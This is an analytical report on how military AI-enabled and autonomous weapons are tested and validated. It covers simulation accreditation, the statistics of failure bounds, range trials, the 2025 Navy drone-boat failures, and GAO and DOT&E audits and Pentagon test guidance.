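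GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency had used many unaccredited models in operational ground tests. In 2016, testers compared simulated tracking data with real data and found that some of the modelled radars performed better than the real ones. This difference had led testers to overestimate how well Aegis, a missile-defence system used on ships and on land, could launch interceptors using data from a distant sensor.

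In another ground test, one element's model rejected the intended simulated threat and ran its own, so the elements were not all responding to the same attack. The test set-up did not record enough data to show whether other elements had done the same. Fault tests have a similar weakness. If the bench's log shows an injected two-second delay, testers still need a separate measurement to confirm that the delay reached the weapon.

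The record has improved since then. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 chapter reports that over 90% of the models of weapons and sensors in ground tests were accredited. The newer threat models and the models of debris after an intercept were not. The high overall percentage is less reassuring if the unaccredited models generate the scene to which all the others respond. A year later, the system-level tests still had no accredited model of Patriot, the Army's air-defence missile system. The Army had used accredited hardware-in-the-loop scenarios in a separate Patriot test in 2024, but accreditation for one test does not cover every other use.

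The Missile Defense Agency has sometimes struggled to keep its tests running in real time as the models became more complex. If a simulator sends a radar picture late, the test equipment may cause the weapon to fail. In fiscal 2025 the agency held a rehearsal that revealed many integration problems before formal testing began.

An all-digital simulator was meant to complement these real-time tests, but the agency stopped funding it in fiscal 2024. According to the follow-up record for GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024), the agency's fiscal 2027 budget request includes a new cloud-based simulation and roughly triples modelling funds. GAO has closed its recommendations on the subject because of new oversight, plans and budget requests, none of which validates a model.

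### Comparing the bench with a live firing

To validate a test bench, engineers recreate a real firing on it. They enter the target's measured path, the weather and the launch conditions, run the engagement many times, and compare the results with what happened in flight. The Missile Defense Agency, for example, reconstructed the flight test FTX-03 in a ground test to help validate its models, Defense Daily reported.

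Comparing only hits and misses reveals little. If the missile hits its target both in flight and on the bench, the bench may still be wrong about how far away the seeker first detected the target. Engineers therefore compare measurements along the way, such as detection range, track error and the time of each command. One way to judge a difference is

z = |live result − average bench result| / √(s² + u²)

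where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the bench results and u is the uncertainty of the live measurement. Suppose the bench predicts first detection at an average of 8.0 kilometres with a spread of 0.3, while the real seeker detects the target at 7.1 kilometres with an uncertainty of 0.1. Then z = 0.9 / √(0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.8. A difference this large would be unlikely if the bench were accurate and the errors followed the usual bell curve. The bench probably makes the seeker look better than it is.

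A small z can also mislead, because widely scattered bench results will produce one for almost any live firing. Before they see the live result, engineers therefore also need to set the largest difference they can tolerate between it and the bench results. For a weapon, that limit should depend on whether the difference could change the decision to fire.

Engineers usually correct a model after such a comparison. If they adjust the seeker model until it predicts 7.1 kilometres, its agreement with that firing is no longer evidence that the model is right. They need another firing to check it, and there may not be one for years. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which protects the United States from long-range missiles, has averaged one intercept test every 1.73 years, according to GAO. THAAD, a mobile missile-defence system, last had an interceptor flight test in fiscal 2019, and DOT&E did not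 expect the next until fiscal 2027.

Even a completed flight test may not produce all the necessary data. The new radar on the destroyer USS Jack H. Lucas tracked two missile targets in fiscal 2024, but anomalies left DOT&E without some of the data it needed to validate a detailed simulation. Combat provides more data to compare with simulations, and the Missile Defense Agency has found its analysis of real attacks highly valuable. But DOT&E has no access to the Army's data on how Patriot has performed in Ukraine.

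### Conditions with no live comparison

At one firing every 1.73 years, a programme would have about six firings in a decade. Four types of target, three kinds of weather and five sensor faults make 60 combinations, so at least 54 would have no live comparison. Sensor faults are likely to be among the conditions without one, because few programmes would use a rare firing on a missile with a deliberately broken sensor.

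Engineers can validate parts of the simulation separately. A captive-carry flight through fog can show whether the bench projects fog realistically, and a power test can show how the computer restarts. Combining the two results assumes that fog does not affect the restart, which is false if the tracker needs a clear view of the target to resume tracking.

Agreement with live tests supports a bench's results more strongly in some untested conditions than in others. If the bench matches live detections at two and six kilometres in clear air, its result at four kilometres is fairly credible. The same agreement is weak support for its results in fog, where different physical effects determine what the seeker detects.

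Bench tests therefore usually provide stronger evidence about faults inside the weapon than about problems in its surroundings. Cutting a real cable gives the computer the same electrical signal as a broken cable, whereas fog added by the scene computer is only a simulation of what the seeker would receive in real fog. A report that gives both tests the same weight overstates the evidence about fog.

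### Synthetic scenes and learned recognisers

A recognition network can respond differently to a computer-generated vehicle and a real one even when both look real to a person. The synthetic vehicle may have cleaner edges or no mud on its sides. The projector also changes the image, since its resistors never glow quite evenly and can't reproduce every temperature.

Haugh and colleagues mention image-recognition systems that learned to tell US from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. A test bench that lit all its vehicles alike would remove that cue, so the network would do worse than on images like those in its training set. If the bench copied the lighting in the training images, the network could do well by relying on brightness rather than on features of the equipment.

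Engineers can separate the effects of the projector and the synthetic scene by showing the network the same scene in three forms. The figures here are invented:

| What the network receives | Tanks recognised | Tractors mistaken for tanks |
|---|---|---|
| A real recording, sent straight to the processor | 90% | 4% |
| The same recording through the projector | 86% | 4% |
| A synthetic copy of the scene through the projector | 97% | 1% |

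The projector makes tanks slightly harder to recognise, while the synthetic scene makes the whole task easier. A programme that tested only synthetic scenes would underestimate the rate of tractors mistaken for tanks by a factor of four. Such an underestimate is particularly likely if the network was trained on images from the same scene software.

Engineers need real recordings from each condition their claims cover. They cannot just multiply the bench's error rate by four, because the difference between bench and real error rates may change in fog or at longer range. Without recordings from a condition, the bench cannot show how often the network will make recognition errors there, but it can still test what the weapon does after one. For example, engineers can force the label "tank" onto a tractor and check whether any other safeguard stops the shot.

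### The limits of a passed test

Suppose engineers correct the age check on the mast weapon and run 500 tests with 80-millisecond power dips, and the weapon never fires on an old image. They have shown that this computer, running this version of the software, responded correctly to that fault in the scenes they used. How much confidence 500 runs justify is a separate statistical question.

The result does not cover faults missing from the test list. An 80-millisecond dip restarts the computer, but a shorter one might corrupt a few memory cells without restarting it. A laboratory bench test also leaves out vibration, salt and dust unless testers add them. Other units of the weapon may behave differently because their power supplies will not all hold their voltage for the same time.

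The tests should also check for unnecessary safety responses. If the corrected weapon restarts after every small dip, it may never fire on an old image, but it may also be out of action when a real threat arrives. Haugh and colleagues note that fail-safe mechanisms themselves need verification, and call for research into making them robust against attacks designed to trigger them.

Software updates can make an earlier pass obsolete. The Missile Defense Agency has kept updating THAAD's radar and fire-control software during the long gap in interceptor flights, and DOT&E says these updates should undergo appropriate operational testing. Engineers can practically do some of that retesting on a bench, where they can repeat every stored fault on the new version without firing a missile. They also need new tests for whatever the update added. If a weapon keeps learning in service, its behaviour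 can change without an update, so even a recent pass may no longer apply.

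## How much a passed test campaign proves

The corrected age check on the mast weapon may still fail in service even if it blocks every old image in 500 power-dip tests. A check that lets through an old image in one of every 200 dips, on average, has about an 8% chance of passing all 500 tests. Testers can't rule out such luck, but they can calculate the highest failure rate that would still give the check a reasonable chance of passing.

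### The zero-failure bound

If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on p, testers look for the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
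|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 50 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The earlier IFF requirement allowed the ship's gun to engage 1 in 10,000 non-hostile contacts and miss 1 in 50 real threats. To support both limits, testers need 30,000 failure-free trials with non-hostile contacts and 150 with real threats. At two minutes a run, the 30,000 trials would occupy a test bench for six weeks. Testing a limit of one in a million for non-hostile contacts would take over 11 years.

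The 95% describes the test method and is not the probability that the weapon is safe. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a campaign of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 1 in 630, and testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit back to 1 in 1,000.

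A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If the requirement is at most 1 failure in 1,000 trials, a weapon that fails once in 3,000 is three times better than required, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a weapon needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 60,000.

The trials must also be independent. A campaign of 3,000 runs might repeat 30 scenes 100 times each, with slightly different noise. If the scene almost entirely determines the outcome, the campaign contains closer to 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is nearly 1 in 10. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models related outcomes by letting one failure change the chance that the next run fails.

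Testers also have to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They find that records which do not separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The same could happen with a gun that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, a rate of 1 in 12,500. If two of those errors were shots at friendly helicopters, and only 500 of the decisions involved helicopters, the gun wrongly fired in 1 of every 250 helicopter decisions.

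### Counting the possible faults

If a weapon has six sensors, and each can have eight types of fault at five severities and four onset times, there are 6 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 960 possible single faults, or 160 per sensor. There are 15 ways to choose two sensors, so faults in two sensors at once give 15 × 160 × 160 = 384,000 combinations. Testing each combination in 200 scenarios takes 76.8 million runs, or about 292 years on one test bench at two minutes a run.

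Even that count depends on arbitrary choices, because real severities and onset times vary continuously. In the driving simulations described earlier, a tester who stopped at a delay of 0.29 seconds would have missed the danger that appeared at 0.58 seconds. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that, for self-driving cars, the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage, because coverage measures record only which conditions the testers have tried.

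Covering arrays reduce the number of runs. A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every setting of each factor appears at least once with every setting of every other factor. With three factors that each have two settings, four runs are enough instead of eight:

| Run | Radar data | Weather | Friendly drone nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Dry | No |
| 2 | On time | Rain | Yes |
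| 3 | Late | Dry | Yes |
| 4 | Late | Rain | No |

The four tests include late data with rain, late data with a friendly drone, and rain with a friendly drone, but no test has all three. If the gun fires at the friendly drone only when the radar data are late and it is raining, it passes all four tests.

Pairwise testing saves more runs as the number of settings grows. Testing all 960 single faults in 200 scenarios takes 192,000 runs, while a pairwise array can take only 1,600, the number needed to run each of the eight fault types once in every scenario. However, some failures may occur only with a particular combination of scenario, fault type and severity. There are 8,000 such combinations, and 1,600 runs can include at most a fifth of them. Pairwise testing is a good trade-off if most failures depend on one or two settings, but nobody can assume that for a tracker whose errors depend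 on timing, geometry and nearby aircraft together.

A covering array also can't provide the 3/n bound, because it gives rare and common conditions similar weight. Its main use is finding faults to fix, and some of those fixes will hardly affect safety. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that in data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues put the share at over 60%. Removing hundreds of such faults may improve safety less than removing one that appears every five years.

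### Splitting the risk by fault

Fault injection makes rare faults easier to study because testers don't have to wait for them. To use the results in a risk estimate, engineers can divide missions into those with a listed fault, those with no fault and those with a fault nobody listed:

P(wrong engagement) = Σ (rᵢ × wᵢ) + r₀ × w₀ + u × w_u

Here rᵢ is the share of missions with fault i, and wᵢ is the probability that such a mission leads to a wrong engagement. r₀ and w₀ are the same quantities for missions without a fault, and u and w_u are the same quantities for missions with unlisted faults. A combination of faults counts as a separate fault.

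If a frozen camera occurs in 1% of missions and the system passes 3,000 test runs with that fault injected, w for that fault is below about 1 in 1,000. The fault therefore contributes less than 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the total. Without injection, testers would need about 300,000 ordinary missions to see 3,000 frozen cameras.

The result depends on the accuracy of both the 1% estimate and the simulation. If the 1% comes from 10 frozen cameras in 1,000 missions, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 1.7%, and at that limit the contribution is 1.7 in 100,000. If the weapon moves to a hotter climate where cameras freeze in 5% of missions, the contribution rises to 5 in 100,000 without any change in the weapon. An inaccurate simulator can also make w wrong.

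Long fault lists need more runs per fault. With 20 independent campaigns of 3,000 runs each, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all 20 are correct can be as low as 36%. Raising the confidence in each limit to 99.75% restores 95% confidence in the whole set, but takes about 6,000 runs per fault, or 120,000 in all.

If missions without a fault make up 95% of all missions and the gun passes 3,000 fault-free runs, their contribution is below about 1 in 1,000. That limit is nearly 100 times the one for the frozen camera. To reduce it to 1 in 100,000, testers need almost 300,000 fault-free runs, and fault injection cannot reduce that number.

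Some simulation methods can help estimate the probability of very rare failures. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) lists several, including importance splitting. Testers divide the path to a failure into stages and start many new simulations from the runs that reach each stage. For the airfield gun, the stages might be losing the track, finding a friendly drone inside the search area and labelling it hostile. If one run in 100 passes from each stage to the next, the failure probability is one in a million, and a few thousand runs per stage can estimate it. This works only if the testers choose stages that lead to the failure.

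Injected runs cannot put an upper limit on the term for unlisted faults. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the chance that the list of assumed faults is complete, and assuming in the worst case that the system fails whenever it is not. This assumption sets w_u to 1, so the term equals u. If one mission in 1,000 has an unlisted fault, the term could contribute 100 times as much as the frozen camera. Engineers can reduce u only by learning about faults from analysis and service. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 by observation alone would take 300,000 missions without an unlisted fault.

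### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

This approach becomes impractical at the low failure rates required in civil aviation. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers could still expect to wait 114 years for a failure.

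Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the required test time enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure after 40 failures and 70 times after 130.

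They also give a simple rule for a tester who begins with no useful knowledge of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours therefore give only a 50:50 chance of another thousand.

Redundant software does not solve the problem. As with redundant sensors, most of the benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli show that testers cannot confirm this for very reliable systems. Testers might calculate that the programs fail together less than once in a billion hours when the true rate is once in 10 million, and a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the error. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

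Weapons rarely need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because defending against an enemy depends on sophisticated technology, whereas simple designs make it easier to protect against internal faults. Simulation can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for one kind of contact, but a large force can require a much lower rate. If 100 guns each assess 50 non-hostile contacts a day, they make about 1.8 million assessments a year. To show with 95% confidence that they would average less than one wrong engagement a year, testers need about 5.5 million trials without a failure.

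British nuclear guidance dealt with this limit by never assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to add separate safeguards. For a weapon, these could include a restricted firing arc.

### Using evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods let testers combine test results with earlier evidence, such as design analysis. But a convenient assumption about the earlier evidence may determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

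Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, develop the method for self-driving cars. Suppose assessors believe with confidence θ that a system's failure probability is at most ε, its engineering goal. They want to claim that it is at most p, a less demanding limit. The worst case puts the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n trials without failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

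θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a weapon with a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a claim of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives these numbers of trials:

| Prior confidence that the weapon meets its goal | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The zero-failure bound takes 3,000 trials to support the same limit, though its 95% means something different. In the car study, classical statistics required 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a vehicle was as safe as a human driver. Assessors who were already 90% confident that the vehicle was 100 times safer than a human driver needed 69 million miles, while those who were 10% confident needed 476 million.

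Strong prior confidence is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. The mast weapon's interlock might justify such confidence about the faults its model covers, but not about a network that mistakes tractors for tanks. Confidence could also come from a manufacturer's record. If assessors start with no opinion and all n earlier products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next will do so at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Few manufacturers could show the record needed to reach 90%, which is eight successes out of eight on similar weapons whose true error rates are known.

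With only this prior belief, the method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however much testing is done. A failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. For one claim about fatal crashes, even assessors with 90% prior confidence needed 3.9 billion miles after a single fatality, compared with 243 million under the classical calculation.

Bayesian methods therefore only partly answer the objections in the 1993 papers. Good earlier evidence can cut the weapon's trials from 3,000 to 830, a useful saving on an expensive test bench, but it cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude unless assessors were already almost certain of the result.

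### Too many decision contexts

In the IDA paper *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) doubt that testers can even obtain a representative sample. An autonomous system's choice depends on its current inputs, its memory, the mission and the possible actions. They call the growth in the number of combinations of these factors a "state-space explosion". The system's responses can also be highly nonlinear, so correct behaviour in two similar situations does not guarantee correct behaviour in situations between them.

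The zero-failure bound holds however many combinations are possible, provided the trials are random draws from actual use. If 3,000 such trials pass without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 whether there are a million possible combinations or a trillion, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country. A very large number of combinations does make it impractical to test every case, and it leaves room for rare failures.

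The stronger part of IDA's argument is that nobody is likely to know the distribution from which to draw test situations, "even in the absence of an adversary". A tester would need to know, for example, how often a drone approaches in rain while a friendly aircraft is nearby and the radar has lost its last three measurements. Picking situations that seem realistic does not produce those frequencies.

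Sparrow and colleagues think testing can still work for some systems. Ordinary tests work well for anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple measurement with a threshold. A gun that fires only on objects above a set speed and below a set height is more like those brakes than like a drone that builds a model of a village and chooses its own targets. For the drone, Sparrow and colleagues would rely on the internal measurements and assurance case described earlier.

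### Enemies and software updates

An enemy can make even a well-chosen sample unrepresentative. Suppose one jamming pattern always makes the airfield gun fire at friendly drones, and testers who generate interference at random produce that pattern on average once in 10,000 trials. They have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without meeting it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can use it in every attack, raising the failure probability under jamming from 1 in 10,000 to 100%. The limit on failure probability calculated from the 3,000 passes is correct for random interference, but it doesn't cover patterns the enemy chooses.

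Testers can run a separate campaign for each known pattern and report the worst result instead of the average. With 40 patterns and 3,000 runs each, that takes 120,000 runs. The reported result then accounts for an enemy who always chooses the worst listed pattern, but it doesn't limit the failure rate under a pattern the enemy invents later. Encounters in service are also not independent, since an enemy who succeeds once will repeat the method.

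Software updates cause another problem, because the earlier trials tested a different system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all testing to be on the same software version for the results to support a reliability claim. Under that strict rule, a gun whose 30,000 runs take six weeks of bench time can never complete a campaign if its software changes every month. Fixing a bug found on run 2,900 also resets the count. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse this could make the system.

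When an update changes little, some of the old evidence could still count. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much could carry over if assessors are fairly sure that the new version is no worse. After 69 million fatality-free miles with the old version, assessors would need another 19 million with the new one if they were 99% sure, but 170 million if they were 80% sure. The reduction in testing depends mostly on that judgement, and a figure near 99% is hard to defend for a retrained recognition network.

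Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. In their example, assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less. The paper leaves software changes to future work. A weapon that moves to a new region and receives an update at the same time needs evidence for both changes, and one that keeps learning in service may need what Tate and colleagues call continuous certification.

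## Range trials and audits of military test programmes

Simulations and bench tests include only the faults that someone has listed. On a test range, a weapon also operates in real rain and radio noise, with a real crew, and these can combine in ways nobody listed. But range time is scarce, so a trial tests few faults and includes even fewer live shots.

### Developmental and operational testing

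In developmental testing, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specification while they can still change the design. They control the conditions and can cause faults on purpose. With the airfield gun, for example, they might fly a target drone along the same path 20 times and interrupt the radar data on half the passes.

In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary soldiers or sailors use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. US law bars major weapons from full-rate production until they have completed an initial operational test. The services' test agencies run these trials, while DOT&E reviews the plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

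The time a crew takes to notice a fault can change its outcome. If designers assume that operators will notice a failed IFF receiver within four seconds, but a tired crew listening to three radio channels takes 12, a drone flying at 50 metres a second travels 400 metres further than the designers expected before anyone notices. A bench test with an engineer at the console would not reveal this delay. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) links software-related military accidents to an acquisition process that often outsources the software and limits input from its eventual users. This argument supports putting crews at the console during developmental testing too, when a confusing display is still easy to change.

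Real surroundings can also supply inputs that no one programmed into a simulator. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) reports that six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications as they crossed the international date line in 2007. Their software apparently could not handle the change of date. The pilots got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. A trial on that route would have exposed the problem, which a simulator with a fixed date would have missed.

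### How few faults fit into a live trial

If the testers of the airfield gun have a range for ten working days and manage 12 runs a day, they can complete 120 runs. At that rate, a weapon with 960 possible single faults, as in the earlier example, would need 16 working weeks for one run per fault.

Only a few of the runs can end in a live shot, because each shot uses up a target and needs a safety zone large enough for a stray round. If the gun fires 12 live shots without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 22%. If the testers divide those shots equally among four kinds of weather, the limit for each kind is 63%.

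Most runs are therefore dry, meaning that the sensors, tracker and crew are real but the release signal goes to a recorder. The 108 remaining runs would support an upper limit of just under 3% on the failure rate if all of them went well and the outcomes were independent. Dry runs can safely include a friendly helicopter, which would be too dangerous to fly in front of a loaded gun with a deliberately broken IFF receiver. They do not test anything that happens after release, such as whether a missile's own seeker picks up the right object.

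Injected faults also create hazards for the range. A missile with false navigation data could leave the test area, so safety staff may insist on a separate device that can destroy it in flight. The test missile then has a safeguard that the service version may lack. Powerful jamming can disrupt airliners and telephone networks nearby, so testers may have to limit its strength or hours.

A trial of 120 runs is much more likely to reveal a common unlisted fault than a rare one. If the fault appears in one run in 50, the testers have a 91% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one run in 1,000, they have only an 11% chance. A clean trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a frequent unknown fault, but weak evidence against a rare one.

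### The drone boats that stopped in the water

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when some of them rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of that report. More than a dozen boats stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the US company Anduril. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked through the night to tow them ashore.

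The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused company representatives of misguiding the military. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration.

Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes Anduril's published reply at length. The company accepts that a software fault forced crews to tow several boats ashore, and says engineers fixed it before testing resumed. It argues that large exercises are the right place for such problems to appear because they connect systems built on different assumptions.

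The boats' failure is good evidence about safe states but not about target recognition, because the boats were not selecting targets. Stopping when the inputs make no sense can be dangerous at sea, although it would be fail-safe for one boat on an empty lake. A current of one metre a second carries an idle boat 3.6 kilometres in an hour, and other vessels have to avoid it. Shared software makes this worse, because one fault can stop a whole group of boats at once and leave too few tow boats to recover them.

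Designers therefore need to specify what happens after the stop. An idle boat could broadcast its position, show warning lights and accept simple steering commands over a separate link. Testers should let a run continue after the system enters its safe state. If they end each run of the airfield gun as soon as it holds fire, they will not learn how long the gun takes to return to service or what the crew does in the meantime.

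Two months later, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California, Reuters reported. While officials tried to fix the software, a drone boat from another manufacturer hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Two systems failed in the same encounter, since one boat stalled and the other did not avoid it.

Weeks before the collision, a support boat was towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock against autonomous mode, according to an article quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*. The message was valid, so a check for corrupted data would have accepted it. The remedy was a physical button on the boats to block such a mistake, similar to the hardware barrier in a fuze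 that software cannot override.

Reuters' source attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. Such interfaces are hard to test separately, because each company may have built its part correctly but to a different specification.

These trials exposed the failures before the boats went to war, but the benefit depends on follow-up testing. Anduril's account of the May fault does not identify the rejected inputs or establish that later trials repeated them. To show that the repair works, testers have to present the same bad inputs again and check that the boat responds safely and does not stop unnecessarily. Normal sailing after a software update is not enough, because the boat may not encounter those inputs.

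### Findings of the 2026 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 audit that included the survey of ten AI projects, puts the Pentagon's reported AI use cases at 378 in February 2026. Six officials had identified operational risks, as noted earlier, but a good test programme finds risks, so the other four projects may deserve more concern, unless they were too new to have been tested. It is more clearly worrying that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment, since no trial can cover every place a weapon will be used.

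Four of the ten also said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, KJZZ reports. Those tenets call for verification and real-time monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo, which does not bind programmes as a formal instruction would. GAO selected the ten use cases, so the proportions among them may not hold for the other 368. The answers also describe procedures, and a project can follow all of them without testing how its system responds when a camera freezes.

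The audit gives more detail on the offices meant to support testing. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where the services share lessons did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. The understaffed division described earlier was supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers.

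GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Neither recommendation would set a test standard for a weapon, but they could still affect testing, because two services may buy drones with the same camera and memory defect. If the services do not share results, the defect may remain in one fleet after engineers have removed it from the other.

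In an earlier audit, officials told GAO in April 2026 that agencies had limited access to technical experts who could assess the performance of AI systems, ExecutiveGov reports. A buyer without such experts depends on the contractor to choose which faults to test, run the tests and interpret the results.

### Staff cuts at the operational test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He also ended its contractor support. In his memo, he described the eliminated work as redundant and not required by law. The services kept their own test agencies, so the order reduced independent scrutiny of trials more directly than it reduced the number of trials.

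The staff cut came less than six months after the office issued its first manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2023 directive lets the office determine how thoroughly programmes must retest a weapon after an update changes its operating states. Each decision requires someone who understands both the change and the earlier evidence. With half the staff, the office must cover fewer programmes, examine each less closely or rely more on the services' own judgement.

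The test office continued to report publicly, and in its fiscal 2025 annual report it still criticised the limited range of threats in missile-defence tests. The effect on less prominent weapons is harder to see, because public reports don't show which questions reviewers never asked. The Pentagon may not know the effect either. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the department shed about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the impact on readiness and operational effectiveness. That finding covers the whole department, so it supports concern about the test office but does not prove that the office's work got worse.

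### Official guidance on testing

The Pentagon published three documents on testing AI and autonomy in less than a year. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing and for live-fire testing, which measures how much damage a weapon causes or survives. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in February 2025, and a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in September.

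The manual implements policy, and the guidebooks recommend practices. The September guidebook covers Directive 3000.09 and separate instructions on general testing, simulation models and cybersecurity, so a tester has to combine several sets of rules in one plan. For example, an image that arrives late because of a network attack is both a cybersecurity problem and a possible cause of an unintended engagement.

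Comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components, and the methods and tools are still emerging, according to the Department of War's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. (The Department of Defense has also used this name since September 2025.) If testers cannot test every fault, their report should list the ones they left out, because commanders may otherwise assume the system passed those tests.

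According to another Department of War page, removing human operators means a system must be evaluated repeatedly as its abilities grow. Repeated evaluation lets users expose problems early, but it spreads the evidence across many software versions. Testers can reduce this spread by retesting minor updates on the bench and saving range time for changes to sensors, recognition or firing rules.

### The counter-drone memo and its corrected copy

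Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems, by contrast, limits repeat safety reviews, as described earlier. It also requires approvers to use existing test results when another part of the government has already cleared a system, according to ExecutiveGov. Any rejected request must go, with a signed explanation, to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against small drones. If an approver does not reply within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's front office.

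Sharing results avoids waste, since a second service learns little by repeating a bench test of the same power supply. Range results are harder to apply elsewhere, because the same gun may face the same type of drone at a desert outpost and at a base beside a civilian airport. If the desert trial included no friendly aircraft, its lack of errors cannot be used to estimate how often the gun would fire at one.

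When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, the memo directs approvers to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that operators can use a system before the longer-term paperwork is complete. But 60 trials without a wrong shot leave an upper limit of about 1 in 20 on the rate of wrong shots. At that rate, a gun that assesses 50 friendly contacts a day could wrongly fire on two or three of them. An interim approval would be easier to defend if it required an operator to authorise each shot and expired unless testers finished the remaining fault trials.

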